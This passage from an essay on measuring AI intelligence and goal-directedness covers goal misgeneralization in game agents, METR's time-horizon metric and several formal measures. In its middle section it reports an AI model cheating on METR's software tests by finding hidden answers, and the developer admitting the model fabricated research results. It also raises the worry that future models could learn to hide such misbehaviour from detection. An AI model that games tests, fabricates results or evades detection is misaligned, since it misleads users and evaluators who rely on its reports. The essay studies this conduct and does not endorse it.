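Their other games provide evidence both for and against the idea that an agent had learned a goal. They trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching a corner of an unfamiliar maze usually requires moving away from it at times, so a simple habit of moving up and right would not be enough. In another maze game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys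 were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect more than it could use. That looks like pursuit of a goal, but the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display, which looks more like a reflex triggered by the sight of a key.

We could test the CoinRun agent on levels where the path to the end first goes left. If it took the detour, "reach the end" would describe the agent better than "move right". If it pushed against the wall, "move right" would be the better explanation, although the agent might instead never have learned to move left for long.

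Evidence from inside the network could also help distinguish a goal from a habit. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels in a maze-solving network that track the location of the cheese. By changing a single number in the network's internal activity, they could change which goal it pursued. They describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. A habit would not need an internal record of a target that researchers can edit. In the corresponding work on CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco found that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but could not tell how.

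Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues do not require such a record, because they treat a goal as a description that fits the behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that the difference may not matter for a sufficiently capable system, which would do the same harm either way. This is a fair point about how dangerous a system is, but it is less convincing about how intelligent it is, since an agent needs a goal, not just a habit, to find another route when its usual one is blocked.

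The CoinRun agent had no way to tell which goal its designer meant, because the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Even the most intelligent learner could have settled on either the coin or the end of the level as its goal. In other cases, having the wrong goal may show a lack of ability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging a target takes capability, because the agent has to work out whether and how it can reach the target.

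This excuse does not apply to an agent that Shah and colleagues describe. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that went the wrong way, the agent followed it and lost points at each wrong sphere. Its observations included those losses, yet it scored far worse than a random agent. It still moved skilfully through a world full of obstacles, but it did not use the evidence that its strategy was failing, so a measure like Υ should give it a lower score.

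### How common the effect is

Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens, because they designed the examples to produce it. They found the agent with the spheres without designing it to misgeneralize. Their other possible example of this kind is a language model that gave advice on shoplifting, but its trainers may have rewarded such answers, in which case it would not be an example of goal misgeneralization.

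Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when training can produce an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose an agent's total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops once an agent is within 0.001 of the best possible average can produce this one. The same agent may do very badly in a setting where the two goals call for different behaviour on most levels.

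The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. In their grid-world experiments, standard training produced the effect. Methods that keep choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result produced it less often, but did not eliminate it. Shah and colleagues found that a simpler remedy worked in CoinRun. They placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to go for it wherever it was. Both approaches need training levels where the two goals require different behavior.

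Chance also affects which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. Many preferred the green line to the yellow gem, while others preferred the gem. The researchers attribute this to the way screens make yellow from red and green light. An agent that had learned to spot the yellow line by its green component would go for a green line, and one that relied on the red component would go for the gem. In a similar experiment with a white line, only one of 512 agents was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one trained agent may therefore reveal little about how another agent trained the same way will behave.

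Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects each. They had trained most of the agents to reach one kind of object and then another. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never trained on, which counts against the idea that they were merely confused. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so an agent's most recent reward is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

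Researchers now connect these results with language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with the finding that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. None of this work measures how often systems in ordinary use have learned a wrong goal, and such a rate would be hard to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* notes that a wrong goal often causes visible failures in real settings, and that developers are unlikely to release a system that fails this way. The cases that reach users would then mostly be those where the wrong goal still gives good results.

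## Language-model agents that cheat on capability tests

An agent with the wrong goal can still pass a test, because most tests check only the result. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship language model, on software tasks. It caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR estimated Sol's ability at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

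### The 50% time horizon

These figures are in hours because METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR describes the procedure on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results.

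The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person took 1 hour and another took 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours.) The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t, which we can write as

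p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is 1/2, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model should complete two thirds of its attempts at 1-hour tasks, a third at 4-hour tasks and a fifth at 8-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

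Like universal intelligence, the time horizon summarises performance over many tasks, and it depends on which tasks are included. METR (2026) reports that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes.

The measure is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks in January, 31 of them took people 8 hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of these and relied on estimates for the rest. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

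Equal ratios between time horizons don't represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

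### Three scores for one model

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In several cases, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of working the answer out. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such attempts, and several people then review the flagged attempts.

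It calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the interval for discarding cheating runs, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, while METR's January note gives the usual margin of error as a factor of about two in each direction, or somewhat more for recent models. The choice of rule for handling cheating runs therefore matters far more than the ordinary uncertainty. METR writes that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities.

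The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol's 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol would appear far ahead of both under either of the other rules.

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves four as intended, cheats in three and fails in three. If k is 1, the horizon is 16 hours times the ratio of successes to failures.

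| Treatment of cheating attempts | Successes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 | 10.7 hours |
| Discard them | 4 of 7 | 21.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10 | 37.3 hours |

If success falls off more slowly, with k at 1/2, the three horizons are about 7, 28 and 87 hours. So when a model solves about half of the longest tasks, rescoring a few attempts can change its horizon a lot.

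METR did reach a view of Sol's ability, but from other evidence. OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

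METR's tracker still had no horizon for Sol in early September, which fits METR's policy of publishing only estimates it is confident in. That month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Finding the hidden answers to an automatic check doesn't help a model when people judge its work, although it could still try to mislead them.

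### What each rule measures

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the intended task when it is free to choose its own methods. This scores the model by the designer's objective, R_E, and is useful for predicting what someone will get if they give the model a job. But the score combines ability with the tendency to cheat, so a model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets the same score as one that could not solve it.

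This rule can also lower a model's score when the model becomes more capable. Suppose the model in the example gets better at noticing loopholes and cheats on one of the four tasks it used to solve. Its successes drop from four in ten to three, and its horizon falls from 10.7 hours to 6.9.

Discarding the cheating attempts is meant to measure how well the model does when it tries to do the task as intended. It works only if the model's reasons for cheating have nothing to do with whether it could have solved the task. In the example, ten attempts with three cases of cheating are consistent with quite different abilities:

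| When the model cheats | Attempts it could have solved as intended |
|---|---|
| Only when it is stuck | 4 of 10 |
| At random | About 5.7 of 10 |
| Only when it could have solved the task, because cheating is quicker | 7 of 10 |

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated gives an accurate estimate of its ability only if the model cheats at random. If it cheats when it is stuck, which seems at least as likely, discarding overestimates its ability because it removes attempts that would have failed. If the model cheats on every attempt at a task, no attempts remain to score. This left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval around its estimate was so wide.

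If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model gets a result that the checking program accepts, by any means. This takes some ability, just as Ring and Orseau's agent needed ability to use its delusion box, and a tester interested in how well a model finds security flaws might want to measure it. But the score also depends on how well the tester has secured the test, so it would fall if METR fixed the bugs, even though the model had not changed.

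The figure of more than 270 hours under this rule is also not an estimate of how long a task Sol can do, because METR's human times measure how long people take to solve the tasks, not how long they would take to find a way round them. If a skilled person could find the loophole in a 16-hour task in 20 minutes, a model that finds it has done the equivalent of 20 minutes of human work, but the curve includes it as a success on a 16-hour task.

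All three scores depend on what METR treats as cheating and whether it detects it, since undetected cheating counts as success under every rule. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from how clearly a task states its rules. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. It said it could be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In that case the usual score would move towards the score by any means, and the models would appear to have become more capable.

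### Three candidates for the internal reward

Sol's cheating is harder to explain by an internal reward, R_I, that differs from what METR wanted than the behavior of the miswired coin player or the bird looking for worms. Their learning or planning used a reward as they acted, but a language model normally stops learning before its developer releases it. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are then fixed, and it receives no reward signal while it works, so we can't read off R_I and add it up.

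The training reward is one candidate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is the designer's objective, from the proxy reward, which is the approximation to it that the agent optimises. For a coding agent, the proxy might be the number of unit tests (small programs that check parts of the code) that its work passes. If Sol was trained on such rewards and some of the tests could be exploited, training could have strengthened a habit of looking for loopholes.

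In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent knows its environment and chooses whatever behaviour maximises the proxy. But a language model with fixed weights may not compute its training reward, and it may have learned some other goal, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

We could also use the score the test gives before anyone reviews it for cheating. Sol's behaviour fits this fairly well, since METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment. But at most Sol acted as if it wanted a high score, because it did not receive the score as a reward and METR calculated the horizons after the attempts were over.

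Third, we might say that a model's goal is to do what the user intends, since developers train models to follow instructions. The model has to infer this intent from the prompt, which may be incomplete. On this view, cheating is a failure either to understand the request or to act on it.

| Candidate | When it applies | Value of passing a test by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | During training only | High if the training tests had similar loopholes, otherwise low |
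| Test score before review | When the checking program runs | Full marks |
| User's intent | Throughout, as far as the prompt conveys it | None |

None of these objectives fits every case. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, quotes OpenAI's report on the model, in which the company acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A fabricated result does not help a user who wanted a real one, and there may be no test to pass. It might have earned a reward in training from a judge who could not tell the difference, but that is a guess about how OpenAI trained the model.

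Good results wouldn't prove that an agent shares its designers' aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that success becomes weaker evidence of shared aims as systems become more capable, since a system with other aims can also benefit from behaving well. It also says that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI is limited and often anecdotal. Sol's cheating shows that it will sometimes use a forbidden method, but not why it does so.

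Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy does worse by the designer's true reward than an agent that behaves randomly. They argue that this is because a random agent is too incompetent to do much damage. A coding agent that took random actions at an electricity company would be unlikely to get any of its changes accepted. A low score by R_E can therefore come from too much ability as well as too little. Sol's cheating was far milder, and the theorem doesn't show that it would lead to anything worse.

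### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

We can avoid some of these difficulties by specifying a goal in the prompt and asking how much of its ability a model uses to pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call this goal-directedness. Their formula is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R_π is the model's actual total reward on the task, R_π₀ is the total for an agent that acts at random, and R_π* is the total the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. E takes the average of each. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow and 0 if it does no better than chance. Everitt and colleagues compare a model with the best it could do itself, whereas dividing by the best attainable total, as we did for the coin players, compares a player with the best possible policy.

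Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm, and a random pair averages 16 cm. In this invented example, both models' towers average 16.8 cm, but the first model is better at measuring blocks.

| Model | Average tower | Average if it used its full ability | Share of the best possible | Goal-directedness |
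|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures well | 16.8 cm | 17.6 cm | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Measures badly | 16.8 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.4 | 1 |

The second model did all it could, while the first used only half of its advantage over chance.

It is difficult to find out what a model could do with its full ability. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that divide into independent parts, and test each part separately. In their tower-building task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes. Each measurement has a random error of about 10%, and averaging four measurements halves the typical error. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these towers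 is their estimate of what the model could achieve.

Three other tasks are similar. In one, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the replies to it include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything, so the model has to measure the blocks first. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks (3, 4 or 5).

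Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't.

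The results also show that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model planned and built perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were highly goal-directed because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building in isolation but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that a model's goal-directedness is fairly stable.

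Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The encouragement helped only a little, and the model still performed well below what it could have achieved.

The method assumes that models do their best in the separate tests. If a model were equally careless there, its estimated ability would be too low and it would appear fully goal-directed. The researchers argue that short tasks demand less persistence. Their results support this, because they found a gap that the length of the text couldn't explain, and that gap would not have appeared if models were equally careless in both. They used only one simple environment, and left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often invented the environment's replies. All eight models date from 2025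 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with a task such as measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early could be pursuing this trained goal very effectively. So a low score shows that the model did not use its abilities for the task, but it may have used them for another goal.

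### Goal-directedness and cheating

This approach is hard to apply to METR's tests because Everitt and colleagues need tasks that divide into independent parts. METR chooses tasks that don't divide easily, since a task that several people could split between them would not really be long. But we can apply the formula to the invented example of ten attempts at 16-hour tasks if we assume that random actions never solve one.

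Suppose the reward is 1 for solving a task as intended and 0 otherwise. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, it solves all four tasks it could have solved, so its goal-directedness is 1. If it cheats only on tasks it could have solved, it solves four out of a possible seven and scores about 0.57. Cheating when stuck doesn't lower the score because it doesn't reduce the model's reward, but most users would still object to receiving a result that only looks correct.

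We can include that objection by setting the reward for cheating to −1. The model that cheats when stuck then averages 0.1 per attempt. It could have averaged 0.4 by admitting failure instead, so its goal-directedness is 0.25. If the reward is instead the unreviewed test score, cheating raises it, so the model looks more goal-directed the more it cheats.

Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. By the designer's objective, the model that measured each block only once and the model that looks for hidden answers both get less done than they could, although the first seems to make too little effort and the second too much. We can see the difference only when we also score the second model on the test's literal result, where it does very well.

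## Measures that treat the goal as a separate input

When an agent's score varies widely with the goal, one response is to make the goal an input to the measure. We then ask how good the agent is at each goal we care about, rather than how intelligent it is.

### Ability relative to a goal

We could write the ability of a policy π relative to a goal G as

A(π, G) = Σ_μ w(μ) · V_G(μ, π)

The goal G assigns a number to any history. V_G(μ, π) is the expected total under G when policy π acts in environment μ, divided by the highest expected total any policy could get there, and w(μ) is the weight given to that environment. The environment no longer contains a reward, only the rules for what happens and what the agent observes. The formula gives the designer's score when G is R_E and the internal score when G is R_I.

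*A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) writes intelligence with two subscripts, x for the agent's capacities and y for the goal. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a forum post that builds on work by Orseau and Ring, defines a program's intelligence relative to a given utility function.

Suppose three robots work in a building with ten rooms. The exit robot has learned to find the way out. The curious robot's internal reward is for entering new rooms. The idle robot gets the same internal reward whatever it does, and it never leaves its charger. Their abilities might be as follows (the figures are invented):

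| Robot | Find the exit | Visit every room | Stay on the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit robot | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Curious robot | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Idle robot | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Each row is a profile of one agent. The curious robot's profile shows that it scores 0.7 for finding the exit but explores perfectly, which a single score by R_E would hide. Profiles also deal with constant rewards. If we added a column for the idle robot's own reward, all three robots would score 1 in it, so the idle robot's 1 would clearly not be an achievement. The internally scored measure used this reward to score only the idle robot.

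Treating the goal as a separate input means giving up an overall ranking, because neither the exit robot nor the curious robot is better at everything. Chen would object to this, since he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two programs. But he also describes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's response to a similar dispute about probability. Carnap found that people used the word both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run, and he thought no broader concept covered both. "Intelligent" may similarly cover more than one kind of ability.

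The table also doesn't show what each robot could do if asked. The idle robot succeeded in staying on its charger and scored 1.0, but the others, which scored zero, could probably do the same if somebody asked them to. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel equate the generality of intelligence with the degree to which a system can "Work on Command". To apply that standard, we would give each robot each goal in turn and see what it did. The idle robot would fail at two of the three goals, and the curious robot would fail too unless its builders had given it a way to take instructions.

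### Goertzel's weighted goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gets back to a single number by giving each goal a weight. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, calls the result pragmatic general intelligence. He wanted something closer than Υ to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula:

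Π(π) = Σ_{μ, g, T} ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ_{g,μ}(|T|) · V(μ, g, T, π)

The agent receives its current goal g as an input alongside its observations, and g determines its reward at each step. V is the expected total reward over a period T in which the agent has that goal. The function ν(μ) weights each environment μ, and γ(g, μ) weights each goal within that environment, so finding the exit could count for more in a burning building than in an empty one. The term τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 otherwise. For example, a tester might rule out judging a robot on finding the exit after one second.

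Υ has weights too, but they depend only on how simple the environment is. Goertzel's formula leaves them open, so an agent has no score until someone chooses ν and γ. For the three robots, in one building and over one period, the choice of γ settles the ranking:

| Weights for exit, every room and charger | Exit robot | Curious robot | Idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
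| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Each robot ranks first in one row. A fire service might choose the top row and a surveyor the middle one. The bottom row is roughly the set of weights we would get by watching how the idle robot spends its time. Π becomes a score by R_E if all the weight goes to the designer's goal, and a score by R_I if it all goes to the agent's own goal. With this formula, the tester still has to choose between the two, but must state the choice as a set of numbers and can mix them.

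Goertzel and Monroe argue in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that any real system with limited resources will have structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it was created. We could therefore weight goals by how much they mattered in those settings. For a robot, this leads back to its designer's objective. For an animal, it leads to something like fitness in ancestral conditions, which raises the same problems with sweeteners and contraception.

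Goertzel summarises intelligence as achieving "complex goals in complex environments", but the formula does not require the goals to be complex. "Complexity" here means whatever ν and γ favour, and the bottom row of the table mostly favours inaction.

He also defines an efficient version, which divides each total by the computation the agent used. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, call this kind of correction "seriously flawed", because an agent that acts very fast and at random can turn a small reward into a large score. The correction also favors agents that do nothing. If the idle robot uses 1 unit of computation and the others use 1,000, the middle row becomes 0.15 for the idle robot, 0.00078 for the curious one and 0.0006 for the exit robot. Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same time budget and count what it achieves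 within it.

A third quantity, intellectual breadth, uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's success is spread over goals and environments. Goertzel treats it as largely independent of how much the agent achieves. For example, with the middle row of weights, and assuming each robot spends the same computation on every goal, the exit robot and the idle robot both have a breadth of about 0.92 bits.

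### Imposing a goal through reward

Legg and Veness built a practical test from Υ that varies the goal by rewarding different behaviour in each environment, without telling the agent what the goal is.

The test generates random bits until they form a complete program in an extended version of BF. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the test doesn't have to calculate the complexity of each environment. An older test did, and had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one with 15 symbols. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions, computes for at most 1,000 steps, and writes out a reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and an observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that run too long, never read input, or never write output. The agent's score is its average result over the sampled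 programs.

Among agents that learn from reward, the test is sensitive to ability. Legg and Veness tested a learner that only tracks the average reward for each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that scored highest in the longest runs. All the scores fell in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because its complicated model of the world takes longer to train. Its score rose consistently when Legg and Veness let it simulate more possible futures before each move. Letting its model take more of the past into account helped only up to a point. These changes affect how well the agent pursues the reward without changing its goal, so the results are good evidence that the test measures what it should for this kind of agent.

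Any agent that ignores the test's reward would score about 0, including a curious agent that learns only from its own prediction errors and an agent whose internal reward is constant. Legg and Veness also added an instruction to BF that writes a random symbol, so some of their environments may contain something like a noisy television, and the curious agent might waste most of its time on the unpredictable output.

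Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, to reduce random variation, and these paired runs could also separate such agents from bad learners. The two results of the agent that acts at random had a very strong negative correlation, because it tended to lose in one run what it won in the other. For the learning agents, pairing the runs usually reduced the variation much less. If an agent scored near 0, strong cancellation between its paired results would suggest that it ignores the reward, and weak cancellation would suggest that it reacts to the reward but fails to gain from it. Strong cancellation would therefore show that the score doesn't measure the agent's ability, but not what the agent could do if it cared about the reward.

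Schaul and colleagues agree with Legg and Hutter that a test needs an imposed goal. They propose sampling games instead of arbitrary programs, and they favour exploration by starting with a learning phase in which rewards don't count. The agent decides when to end this phase, after which the game restarts and only the agent's average result matters. An agent that is curious early on and then plays to win would do well, but one that is only ever curious might never end the learning phase, and would then score 0.

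### Inferring the goal from behaviour

We could instead start from what the agent does and look for the goal that explains it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in describing a system as having goals when this helps us predict it.

For a given goal, they consider every level of success that some policy could reach, and for each level take the policy that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. This gives a range of models, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. They then find the model that best predicts the agent's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than guessing does:

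MEG = max over π′ of E_π[log π′(a | s) − log(1/n)]

π′ is one of the models, a is the agent's action, s is what the agent knew when it chose, and n is the number of actions available. For several decisions, the terms are added together. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Their example is a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, whereas guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The rest of the table applies the same formula to other mice and to another goal:

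| Mouse | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the side it didn't visit last time | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

MEG gives the maximum score for avoiding the cheese, much as the absolute value of Υ did for seeking punishment. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. The mouse in the fifth row is a simple curious agent, and neither goal distinguishes it from a random one. It would get 0.69 if we added the goal of visiting the neglected side, but we would have to think of that goal and record where the mouse went last. If the curiosity reward depended on a changing predictor, we would also need to know the predictor's state. When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott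 and colleagues search a class of possible goals, but the tester still chooses the class.

Doubling a reward doesn't change MEG, so MEG avoids the scale problem of internal totals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no agent can be goal-directed towards something its actions can't affect, so a constant reward always gives 0. The silent coin player with a constant reward therefore no longer outscores everyone. But the player rewarded for silence gets ln 4, or about 1.39, per round, because silence is the only best choice out of four. The player that always guesses 1 also gets 1.39 when the goal is to guess correctly. MEG measures how clearly behaviour fits a goal, even a trivially easy one, so to measure ability we would still have to work out how hard the goal is.

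In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) test whether a system has a goal at all by comparing two explanations of its behaviour. A "device" follows a table that lists a response to each situation, while an "agent" mostly takes the best action for some goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation, starting from 50% for each.

The test world is a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a mistake, while a device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas for six moves and are not experimental results. The first two paths lead only to the red balloon, by the single shortest route, and the last two lead away from every balloon.

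| Path | Probability of the moves, if an agent | Probability of the moves, if a device | Chance that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the red balloon | 1/28 | 1/84 | 75% |
| To the red balloon with two turns | 1/28 | 1/2,800 | 99% |
| Straight, away from every balloon | 1/5,103 | 1/84 | 2% |
| Two turns into an unexplored room | 1/5,103 | 1/2,800 | 35% |

The cell in front is empty each time the system turns, so a table of reactions doesn't explain why it sometimes turns and sometimes goes straight on. The last path could belong to a curious agent. Its moves are the same as those of the system in the second row, but it gets 35% instead of 99% because exploring isn't on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues also let an agent switch between goals, but only rarely, which may not suit a curious agent that moves on as soon as it has seen something.

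Adding a constant reward to the list would not help explain anything. Every action would be equally good under that reward, so it would predict random moves, and a robot that sits on its charger would look like a device.

Unlike Υ, the method can recognise skill in systems that ignore reward. Orseau and colleagues give the example of one part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which chooses a move directly from the position on the board. Described as a device, it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the statement that it wants to win at Go is very short. The method would presumably also identify Deep Blue, which scores 0 on a symmetric version of Υ, as an agent that wants to win at chess, and we could then score its skill at chess.

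Once we have inferred a goal G, we can calculate A(π, G). But every policy is optimal for some reward, so a search over all rewards would make every agent look perfect. Orseau and colleagues can guard against this by giving complicated goals less weight, though how much less is partly a matter of tuning. If only a description's length counts, any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed length, so the distinction between agents and devices weakens. If slow programs also get less weight, the agent explanation may have an unfair advantage because its planning time isn't counted, and they suggest penalising goals twice as heavily to compensate.

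*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that complexity is a property of how we describe something and need not be related to how well it performs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. This doubt seems right for the thermostat, since Orseau and colleagues say that we can describe it as reacting to the temperature or as trying to control it, and that the two descriptions are about equally short. The doubt is less worrying for a system that finds its way round obstacles to the same place every time, because few simple descriptions fit that behaviour.

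### Replacing reward with utility functions

*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, another forum post, proposes rewriting Υ in terms of utility functions. It suggests averaging over all utility functions, giving simpler ones more weight, so that one can measure an agent's intelligence without knowing its utility function.

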